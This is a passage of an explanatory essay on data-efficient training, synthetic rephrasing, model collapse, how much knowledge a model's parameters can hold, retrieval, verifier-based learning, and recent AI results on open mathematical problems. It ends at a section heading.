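Some of the reported gains are large. Qin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which rephrased web pages made training about 3 times as fast, and a 2025 study in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made it 5 to 10 times as fast. These figures measure the training needed to reach a given loss, so they don't show how much original text a developer could do without.

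In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) directly measured the saving in text. They started with 164,000 web documents (200 million tokens) and used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each one up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. They then trained models with 300 million parameters and tested them on ordinary web text, not on rewritten text.

| Training text | Saving in original text |
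|---|---|
| Originals only, with repeated passes and strong weight decay | none |
| Originals and 32 separate rewrites of each | 1.48 times |
| All the rewrites joined into one long document, followed by the original | 1.64 times |
| Originals split into pieces, with an explanation of how each part leads to the next | 1.80 times |

Putting the original last in the joined documents worked slightly better than putting it first, perhaps because reconstructing a detailed document from summaries is harder, and so more instructive, than summarising it. The savings from rephrasing also add to those from ensembles, so the two methods probably teach the model different things.

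Rewriting documents is another way to use compute to get more text. Thirty-two rewrites of every document, at an average of 708 tokens each, total about 3.7 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 6 × 10^19 FLOP to generate them, around 165 times what the small model needs for one pass over the originals.

Larger models may gain less from paraphrased text. Qin and colleagues found that, at 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrases helped more than repetition for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters but less for those above 190 million. Extrapolating, they expect paraphrasing to be ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more. However, their paraphraser had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a better one might have produced more useful text.

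### Whether rewriting adds anything

One objection is that rewriting a text changes its form but adds no facts. If a medical leaflet doesn't give the correct dose of a drug, no number of paraphrases will supply it. Under a theorem called the data processing inequality, a procedure that uses only a text can't produce more information about the world than the text already contains.

The theorem limits what the rewritten text can contain, but not how much of it a model learns. Real models have limited size and training time, so they never extract everything. A model trained on a leaflet that states the dose once, in the middle of a table, may learn to complete that table but not to answer a patient's question. Rewriting the leaflet as questions and answers adds no information, but it makes the dose easier to learn and use. The student that improved on a teacher of its own size is a clear example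 of learning more from the same text, because both had the same 200 million tokens.

The rephrasing experiment is less clear because Llama 3.1 was trained on trillions of tokens and could have added knowledge that the 164,000 documents lacked. Kim and colleagues give several reasons to think this doesn't fully explain the benefit. The benefit grew when they made the student model five times larger, although a stronger student should have had less to learn from the same teacher. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, Llama 3.1 8B improved at a factual task by training on its own rephrasings. Other studies found that making the rewriting model larger stops helping beyond a certain size.

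These are decent arguments, but none of them measures how much of the 1.8-fold saving came from outside knowledge. A clean test would train the rewriter only on the same 200 million tokens. The team considered this impractical because a model trained on so little text can't follow instructions to rewrite anything.

Rewriting therefore gives the strong claim limited support. It could help a model learn what the written record already contains, but it can't fill gaps in that record.

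### Model collapse

Training on model-written text can also make models worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* how models degrade when each generation learns from text that the previous generation wrote, a process called model collapse.

When each model learns from text written by the previous one, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model copies this rate perfectly. If it writes 1,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them mentions the disease. A successor trained only on those documents will never learn about it, and neither will any later generation. Small errors can also build up, because each model is trained on its predecessor's mistakes as if they were correct.

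This happens when generated text replaces human text. If every generation of models also trains on the original documents, the disease stays in the training set, and each model has real examples to correct it. Kim and colleagues avoided collapse in their 2025 self-training experiment by mixing the original tokens with the generated ones.

The q0 method also keeps training on human text. Each copy learns partly from its predecessor, over as many as 96 cycles, but the actual next token always has slightly more weight than the predecessor's probabilities. Learning from the predecessor improved the result rather than causing collapse. Without it, the loss after 256 passes was 3.028 instead of 3.003.

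Keeping the original text in a mixture with model-generated text preserves only the information the original contains. If a model invents a false claim about something the original never mentions, nothing in the mixture will correct it. A developer would need a verifier or a new observation to catch the error.

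## How compactly a model can store knowledge

Even an algorithm that learned everything in a text would have to store what it learned in a limited number of parameters. If a better encoding could fit far more knowledge into the same space, a small, cheap model might hold most of the written record. Information theory limits how much knowledge a given number of parameters can hold, and several teams have measured how much language models store.

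### Prediction as compression

A program that predicts text well can also compress it. Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same language model. The sender can turn a whole text into one number between 0 and 1 by a method called arithmetic coding:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into one piece for every possible first token, each as wide as the probability the model gives that token.
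2. Keep the piece for the token that actually comes first, and divide it in the same way for the next token.
3. At the end of the text, send the shortest binary number that pins down the remaining piece.

The receiver runs the same model and recovers each token by checking which piece the number falls in. A token with a probability of 1/2 halves the range and adds one bit to the message, and a token with a probability of 1/8 adds three bits. The length of the message is therefore almost exactly the model's total loss on the text, divided by 0.693 to convert natural logarithms to bits, so a model with a lower loss compresses the text better.

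Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can have a shorter average length than the entropy of its source, a measure of how unpredictable the source is. The term E in the Chinchilla formula is an estimate of this minimum.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used Chinchilla to compress the first billion bytes of an old copy of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size. The common program gzip compressed them to 32.3%, and LZMA2, a stronger program, to 23.0%. Chinchilla may have memorised some of this text, because its training data included Wikipedia. But it also compressed photographs and recorded speech better than their standard formats, PNG and FLAC, although its developers had trained it mainly on text.

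These figures leave out the model itself, which takes up 140 gigabytes. Chinchilla saves about 0.15 gigabytes more than LZMA2 per gigabyte of text, so it would have to compress nearly a terabyte before the savings matched its own size. A tiny Transformer with 3.2 million parameters did better on this single gigabyte, compressing it to 17.7% of its original size with the parameters included.

Delétang and colleagues also mention that the sender can transmit the training program instead of the parameters. The receiver then trains the same model on the text as it arrives. The message's length is the total loss during training plus the length of the program. By this measure, a more data-efficient algorithm is a better compressor, because its loss falls sooner. But the receiver has to repeat the whole training run to read the message.

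### Regularities and arbitrary facts

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print the first billion digits of π, so those digits have very low complexity. The results of a billion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of results. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, though a good compressor gives an upper limit.

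Human knowledge includes facts that can be derived from a few rules and facts that have to be stored individually. Anyone who can add doesn't need to memorize the answer to every sum. Centuries of planetary tables can be approximated closely from a few laws of motion and some starting positions. But a person's date of birth can't be derived from other facts. If it could be any day in a 200-year span, recording it takes about 16 bits, whatever the algorithm.

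A better algorithm could find regularities that earlier ones missed, and so reduce what looked like many separate facts to a few rules. But once it has found every regularity, the arbitrary facts left over still take up their full space.

### How many bits fit in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage by training models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random. Together, these six facts contained 47.6 bits of information per person, not counting the name. To calculate how much a model had learned, they used its loss on only the words that stated these facts.

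The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. After seeing each fact about 1,000 times, they stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with about 260 million parameters could hold the names and details of 10 million people. The models' design made almost no difference to how much they stored. After this much training, even removing the layers that researchers had thought stored most facts had no effect.

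Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training didn't reduce the stored knowledge, so the models held about 2 bits of knowledge in each 8-bit parameter. Even a perfect algorithm could therefore store only about four times as much in the same space. Rounding to 4 bits cut the stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Models that saw each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. The exposures can be worded differently. Training on 40 versions of each biography written by another model, each repeated 25 times, worked almost as well as training on 1,000 distinct versions. Varied wording also matters for using the facts. In earlier work, models trained on a single fixed biography per person could memorise the text but could hardly ever answer questions about it.

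Better training methods can help much more when the text is messy. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, and models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge after 100 exposures. Adding a marker at the start of every useful passage, much like the name of a reliable website, cut the shortfall to a factor of 2. This simple change increased storage tenfold, but it only brought the models back towards the usual limit.

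*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models can store using random data. The team trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 704 bits and has no pattern to learn, so a model can only memorise it. The team then used each trained model to compress the sequences and counted the bits saved as memorised information. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

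This is a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to store the data. But doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average amount of stored data only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats this kind of measurement with random labels and finds only 0.78 bits per parameter.

| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
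|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter are compatible because they measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts, although their models also had to learn English sentences and connect each fact to a name. Morris and colleagues counted every token. They also trained their models for much longer: a million steps with 2,048 sequences each would show a model every sequence in a set of 100,000 about 20,000 times. So 2 bits is probably the better guide to how much usable factual knowledge a model can store, while 3.6 bits is closer to its raw storage capacity.

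### Why a model has to generalise or discard

Developers now commonly train models on 15 trillion tokens or more. At a loss of 1.9 nats per token, slightly better than the refitted formula predicts for Chinchilla, a model fails to predict about 2.74 bits (1.9/0.693) of each token, or about 4.1 × 10^13 bits across 15 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion parameters, at 3.6 bits each, can hold 3.6 × 10^12 bits, less than 9% of that total. Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, could hold about 0.07%.

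These figures already account for the regularities that bring the loss down to 1.9. Whatever encoding it uses, a model must either find further regularities or discard most of the information that remains.

Morris and colleagues saw this transition in models trained on real text. While a dataset fitted within a model's capacity, the model memorised particular passages. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, the model memorised less and started to predict unfamiliar text better. One explanation is that a model with no space left has to use the same parameters for many passages, which favours patterns those passages share. With enough text, the models could complete passages from their training data no more often than new ones.

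Discarding most of the text may not matter much, since a lot of it is spam, repetition or rephrasing. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks total about 20.5 billion words and contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, that knowledge would fit in a model with 7 billion parameters.

The estimate of 14 billion bits is more of a judgement than a measurement, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. At 0.8 words per token and a loss of 1.9, the same books and articles contain about 70 billion bits, including every choice of wording. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with about 20 billion parameters could store that much, and one with a trillion parameters could store 50 times as much.

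So storage capacity isn't a serious obstacle to the strong claim if "essential human knowledge" means roughly what is in textbooks and encyclopaedias. Learning it could still take a lot of compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a thousand passes over 20.5 billion words would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice Chinchilla's training compute. Fewer passes would probably be enough, because important facts appear in many places. The storage limit matters much more for obscure facts, such as the details of individual companies, villages and lawsuits.

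### Smaller models that reason better

If some kinds of knowledge compress and others don't, newer models of a fixed size should get better at reasoning but barely improve at recalling rare facts. There is fairly good evidence for both predictions.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines capability density as ability per parameter, relative to other models. It finds that density doubles about every 3.5 months, which is roughly 11-fold growth a year, and predicts that the trend will continue for a considerable time.

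*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested whether this also applies to facts. Its 1,400 questions cover seven levels of obscurity and ask for facts such as when a museum opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Storing the exact year a university was founded takes about 9 bits, even for someone who already knows it was in the last five centuries.

Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Size alone explained 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used for each token, presumably because facts are spread across all the experts.

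Li then estimated how scores changed over time for models of the same size. GPQA Diamond and the two versions of MMLU test reasoning and academic knowledge, while SimpleQA questions have short factual answers.

| Test | Open models compared | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | +1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | +0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | +0.58 points |
| Li's questions | 100 | +0.13 points |
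| SimpleQA | 10 | +0.03 points |

If the densing law applied to rare facts, scores on Li's questions would have risen by 1.29 points a month. The 95% interval for the measured change runs from −0.04 to +0.33 points a month. Li calls this indistinguishable from zero, but it doesn't rule out useful gains. A tenfold increase in model size raises scores by only 16 points, so the top of the interval corresponds to models storing about 1.8 times as much per parameter each year. The data do rule out the 11-fold yearly gain in storing rare facts that the densing law would imply.

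The test's design also ties scores partly to model size. Li sorted the questions by difficulty using six models of increasing size, and dropped any question that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one missed. An AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li's direction, and Li revised it after outside readers found that the program didn't score answers the way the paper described. SimpleQA is a useful check because somebody else designed it, and it shows the same flat trend, though only for ten models.

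Developers increasingly train on text that resembles the GPQA and MMLU tests, as Millidge argued about Qwen3, so higher scores don't necessarily mean that models reason more compactly.

Li also estimates a model's size from its score. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15 trillion. The method is very rough, and it underestimates the size of models that decline to answer when they are unsure. It estimates about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 236 billion for its successor, Opus 4.8, mainly because the newer model declines more often.

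How well a model recalls a fact depends on how often that fact appears in writing, as well as on the model's size. Li found that models recognised the names of the most widely covered places and institutions 73% of the time, but their founding years only 47% of the time. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention when it opened. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds a similar pattern for scholarly references, with recall following an S-shaped curve that depends on both model size and how much the training text covers a topic. Increasing model size mostly improves recall of less-cited work.

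### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of a set of Wikipedia pages. Frontier models had stored the rare facts almost as often as the popular ones, but had more trouble recalling the rare ones without first writing out their reasoning. If this result holds, better algorithms could improve recall without any more storage.

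This could be consistent with Li's results, since frontier models may well store nearly all of Wikipedia and still lack much of the information that isn't in it. Even an unpopular Wikipedia page is easy to find, and websites often copy from it, while Li's hardest questions are about things that few documents mention. The best models answered only about a quarter of those questions correctly. Letting models reason first raised scores by 2.3 points on average, mostly on questions of medium difficulty, and didn't help with the most obscure ones.

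*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports a hint of hidden knowledge in small models. Even on subjects where the models almost never produced the right answer, they ranked it above a random wrong one at least half the time. But guessing would also be right half the time, so the results closest to half are very little evidence of knowledge.

### Retrieval and a small reasoning core

A model doesn't need to store a fact that it can look up. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's prompt. At two bytes per token, the whole effective stock of 300 trillion tokens would take up about 600 terabytes, or 30 large hard drives. None of the text has to be discarded, and an editor can correct an error without retraining the model. Li cites earlier research in which retrieval succeeded on less popular facts that models had failed to recall.

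Andrej Karpathy, who built nanochat, has proposed taking this much further. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he described a "cognitive core", a model that keeps the ability to reason but looks up most facts instead of memorising them. He thought a very capable core might need only about a billion parameters. In his view, most web text is so poor that today's models use much of their capacity to memorise it, and this memory can interfere with general reasoning.

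Looking things up could take little compute. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a billion-parameter core could process 10,000 tokens of reference text with about 2 × 10^13 FLOP. A trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters would need the same compute to process ten tokens. A mixture-of-experts design would narrow the gap, but the core would still use far less compute per token.

Retrieval depends on searching for the right thing. A core whose training data never mentioned a rare disease might not search for it when given the symptoms. If the core relies on the search program to link the symptoms to the disease, the search program needs some of the missing knowledge.

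### Engram's lookup memory

DeepSeek's Engram puts the lookup inside the model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that Transformers waste computation recognising familiar phrases. In an example it cites, a model took six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person. Its early layers had identified only the country of Wales.

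Engram works in three steps:

1. It takes the last two or three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters, and converts them into row numbers in a very large table.
2. It fetches the numbers stored in those rows, which the model learned during training.
3. It compares them with the context so far and multiplies them by a value between 0 and 1, called a gate, before adding them to the model's calculation.

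The gate is necessary because a phrase can mean different things and different phrases can share a row. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that the gate suppresses the stored numbers when they don't fit the context.

Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens, using the same compute per token. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, and the other had fewer experts and used 5.7 billion of its parameters for lookup memory.

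| Test | Without Engram | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 5.0 points |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1% | 73.8% | 3.7 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 3.0 points |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3% | 30.7% | 2.4 points |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 1.9 points |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 0.2 points |

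Surprisingly, the added memory helped more with reasoning than with recalling facts. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the lookup does what the early layers would otherwise do, which leaves more layers for reasoning. The fifth layer of the Engram model was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the ordinary model.

In smaller experiments, models performed best when the memory held 20% to 25% of the parameters that aren't used for every token. Larger shares made performance worse, because the memory is a table and can't replace calculation that depends on context.

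Engram lets a model store more knowledge with little extra compute, but the entries are still parameters, so they can hold only a limited number of bits. The input tokens alone determine which rows the model needs, so a computer can keep the table in ordinary memory and fetch rows in advance. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed the model by less than 3%. Expanding the lookup memory from 5.7 to 18.5 billion parameters raised the PopQA score to 21.2% with no extra compute per token. By September 2026 DeepSeek was using the method at a much larger scale, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion lookup parameters. A Qwen model also uses a version of Engram.

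### Whether reasoning can do without stored knowledge

Li's results suggest that reasoning and recall are at least partly separate, since one improved at a fixed size while the other barely changed. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) tries to separate them by training models on anonymised text. On LAMA, a test of stored facts, a model trained this way with 1.7 billion parameters scored 3.9%, compared with 34.7% for one trained on ordinary text. When the models could read a passage containing the answer, the knowledgeless ones were better at judging whether their answers were right. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 9.1 percentage points, compared with 12.8 for the ordinary models.

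This supports part of Karpathy's proposal, because a model that can't answer from memory has to rely on what it reads. But answering a question about a passage takes much less reasoning than planning an experiment or finding a fault in a proof. Anonymising text also hides who did something but leaves in most of what happened and why, so the models could still learn that ice melts and debts have to be repaid, the sort of knowledge Lenat wanted to write down for Cyc.

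Engram's results don't settle whether reasoning can be separated from recall. The rest of the network reasoned better when a table handled some of the recall, so the two may be separable. But the network and the table were trained together, and the improvement came from making more knowledge immediately available, not from removing it.

A model probably doesn't need to store most birthdays and founding years, because it could look them up. It is much less clear that it could leave out concepts such as a mortgage, a control group or an immune response, because it would need them to interpret the documents it looked up. Concepts also contain more regularity than birthdays, so they should take up less space, but nobody has shown that a billion parameters are enough for all of them. A core that stored the concepts and looked up the details would still be at a disadvantage to a model that stored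 both. An expert sometimes notices a connection between two details because they remember both, but a core that had looked up the first might have no reason to look up the second.

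## Whether new knowledge can be worked out from existing knowledge

Someone who connects two recorded facts can learn something that neither record states. The strong claim is true only if an AI can do at least some of this, and it would matter much more if an AI could do a lot of it. But the data processing inequality, the theorem behind the objection that rewriting a text adds no facts, seems to show that nobody can get new knowledge from old data.

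### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another in bits of mutual information, written I. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a witness reports the result correctly 90% of the time. A listener has one bit of uncertainty about the coin before the report and about 0.47 bits after it, so the report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin.

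A computer can then process the report in any way, as long as it gets no other evidence about the coin. If W is the world, D is a dataset about it and Z is anything calculated from D alone, then

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; D)

By the data processing inequality, the computer can lose some of the 0.53 bits but can't add to them. If D is everything people have written, it seems to follow that no algorithm can learn anything about the world that people haven't recorded.

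The theorem is correct, but it rules out less than it seems to, because I(W; D) includes everything that a reader with unlimited time could infer from D. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so by this measure anyone who has the number already has the factors. The same is true of the 617-digit numbers that protect much of the internet's traffic, even though no existing computer can factor them in a useful amount of time.

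Axioms determine their theorems in the same way. A proof adds no information to the axioms in this sense, but mathematicians clearly learn something when they find a proof.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that depends on how much computing the observer can do. Given data X and a time limit T, the observer looks for the program P that runs within the limit and makes this total as small as possible:

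|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions, as in arithmetic coding. If P* is the best program, then:

- The epiplexity of the data is |P*|, the amount of structure that this observer can find.
- The time-bounded entropy is E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the part that still looks like noise to this observer.

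Conway's Game of Life shows how computation can produce structure for an observer to learn. It is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules fit into a few lines of code, and they are all an observer with unlimited time needs. The rules produce "gliders", patterns of five live cells that move one square diagonally every four steps. To predict where a glider will be after 400 steps on a grid of a million cells, the observer with unlimited time can update every cell at every step, which takes 400 million updates. An observer who has learned about gliders can predict that it will have moved 100 squares diagonally without doing those updates. This observer needs a longer program that includes facts about gliders, because it doesn't have time to run the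 short one.

Computation doesn't always produce something to learn. A pseudorandom generator can stretch a 256-bit secret into a million bits that look like coin tosses, but the Shannon entropy of the output is still only 256 bits. Assuming that secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer with a realistic time limit, the output contains nearly a million bits of noise and almost no structure.

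For a neural network, epiplexity is estimated roughly as the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 nats per token over a million tokens, the area is a million nats, or about 1.4 million bits. On random text the loss would never fall below that of a uniform guess, so the estimate would be close to zero.

Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer can extract, but not whether that structure is useful. It gives the strong claim a reasonable theoretical basis, since there can be more to learn from a fixed record than anyone has learned so far. But how much an observer can learn depends on its compute limit, T, so learning more may take more compute than the strong claim assumes.

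### Learning with a verifier

Developers already turn computation into new training data by a simple procedure:

1. A model proposes an answer, a move or a proof.
2. A verifier checks it.
3. The developer trains the model to produce more of what passed.

This works because checking is often much easier than finding. Multiplying 89 by 97 is easier than factoring 8,633.

AlphaZero is the purest example because it started with random play and no human games. Given a position, its network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search program uses those suggestions to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. When the game ends, the rules determine who won, and the training program adjusts the network to suggest the moves the search favored and to predict the actual result. The improved network then makes the next search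 better. All the information in the network comes from the rules and the computation, which is why Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero as one of their puzzles for the classical theory.

Reasoning models learn from problems with checkable answers. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem and 4 are right. If each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each reward, so right attempts score +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. It then makes the tokens in right attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way in 2025, without giving it human-written solutions to imitate at this stage. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

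If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, this will happen with more than 99.8% of groups of 16. Developers therefore need a supply of hard problems that the model can sometimes solve, and people have written most of them.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) has the model write its own problems. It starts with a pre-trained language model, so "zero" refers only to the data for this later stage. The model proposes short computer programs with inputs, and a computer runs them to check that they work, are safe and give the same output every time. Each valid program can then become three kinds of problem. Suppose a program reverses a list and drops the first item, so that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 3]:

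- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input, and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that works. Here [3, 1, 7] would do as well.
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs, and has to write the program.

The model also earns a reward for proposing problems it solves only some of the time, which keeps their difficulty near the limit of its ability.

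| Method | Who sets the problems | What checks the answers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The system, by playing itself | The rules of the game | The rules |
| Training on checkable problems | Mostly people | An answer key, a test suite or a proof checker | Text for pre-training, problems and often answers |
| Absolute Zero | The model | A computer that runs the program | Text for pre-training and the three kinds of problem |

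A program's output follows from its code, so Absolute Zero can't discover how a drug affects the liver, however long it runs. It can only get better at reasoning, which might later help answer that question.

### Whether this training creates abilities

AlphaZero must have acquired its ability during self-play, because its network started with random weights. With language models, it is harder to tell whether an ability came from later training, because the pre-trained model might already have been able to solve the problem, even if it rarely did.

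In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether training with verifiers gives models new reasoning abilities. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, which reveals abilities that a single attempt usually misses. For example, a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. The models trained with verifiers did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and then solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models choose good reasoning paths that they could already produce.

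*Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a stranger result. A Qwen mathematics model improved by about 21 percentage points on a standard test when it was rewarded at random, compared with about 29 when it was rewarded for right answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from abilities the model already had. But the effect was mostly absent in other model families, which suggests that it depends more on Qwen than on this kind of training.

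By contrast, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argue in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments stopped too soon. They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied problems. It then solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had, especially in areas where the original was weak.

These results are compatible if short training mainly brings out existing abilities and long training can build new ones from them. The line between bringing out an ability and building one is also blurry. If a model would find a certain proof once in a trillion attempts, its ability to find that proof is of no practical use, and training that raises the rate to one in ten has created something useful. The sceptical answer is rather encouraging for the strong claim, because if training with verifiers only brings out what models learned in pre-training, then they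 have already learned more from the written record than they normally show.

### Open mathematical problems

Mathematics is the best place to look for new knowledge derived from existing knowledge, because a proof requires no observation of the world and a computer can check it. If someone writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for this purpose, a program can confirm that every step follows.

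In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a test made of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 of the 652 still open as especially significant and difficult. Each AI model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

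GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two problems. It found a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
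| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Together, the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The successful attempts were cheap, so nearly all of the money went to failed ones. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems solved none of them.

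The conditions were a fairly good test of whether new knowledge can be worked out from existing knowledge. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the models had no internet connection, but they had mathematical software, an offline library of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier, and whatever they remembered from training. Nobody had solved any of the problems as of August 2026, so the models couldn't have memorised the solutions.

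The low score may understate what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean is a separate and sometimes enormous job. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture with an 18-page argument. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the original could cite.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. One of the results is a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's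 *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI didn't release the prompts, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and reproduce the results.

Mathematicians have checked only part of the collection. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also undermined the other two, and it revised 14 more (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof in Lean.

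Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the others to be correct or fixable, though he thinks some will have errors, possibly serious ones. Even with a Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and decide whether the result matters.

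Bloom's list is the best evidence that many of the results are real. By 29 October, Epoch AI had counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them by OpenAI's release. Bloom had picked the problems before anyone had a solution, so OpenAI couldn't have made the list look easy by choosing what to publish. If the count is right, a quarter of these hard open problems were solved within about two months, mostly by AI.

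Some of this work recombines ideas that were already in print. OpenAI had announced ten earlier results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to experts who spoke to Scientific American, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The complaint about credit is fair, but reusing those ideas is consistent with the strong claim that more can be worked out from existing ideas than people have worked out so far.

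The results do count against the part of the strong claim about compute. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down and carries a prize of $1 million. *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) cites a report that more than 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens. That is about 650 times Patel's estimate of the number of tokens a person hears and reads by the age of 18. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, has said only that the problem is "apparently" solved. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem also accuse OpenAI of using their ideas and data, which the company denies.

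### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

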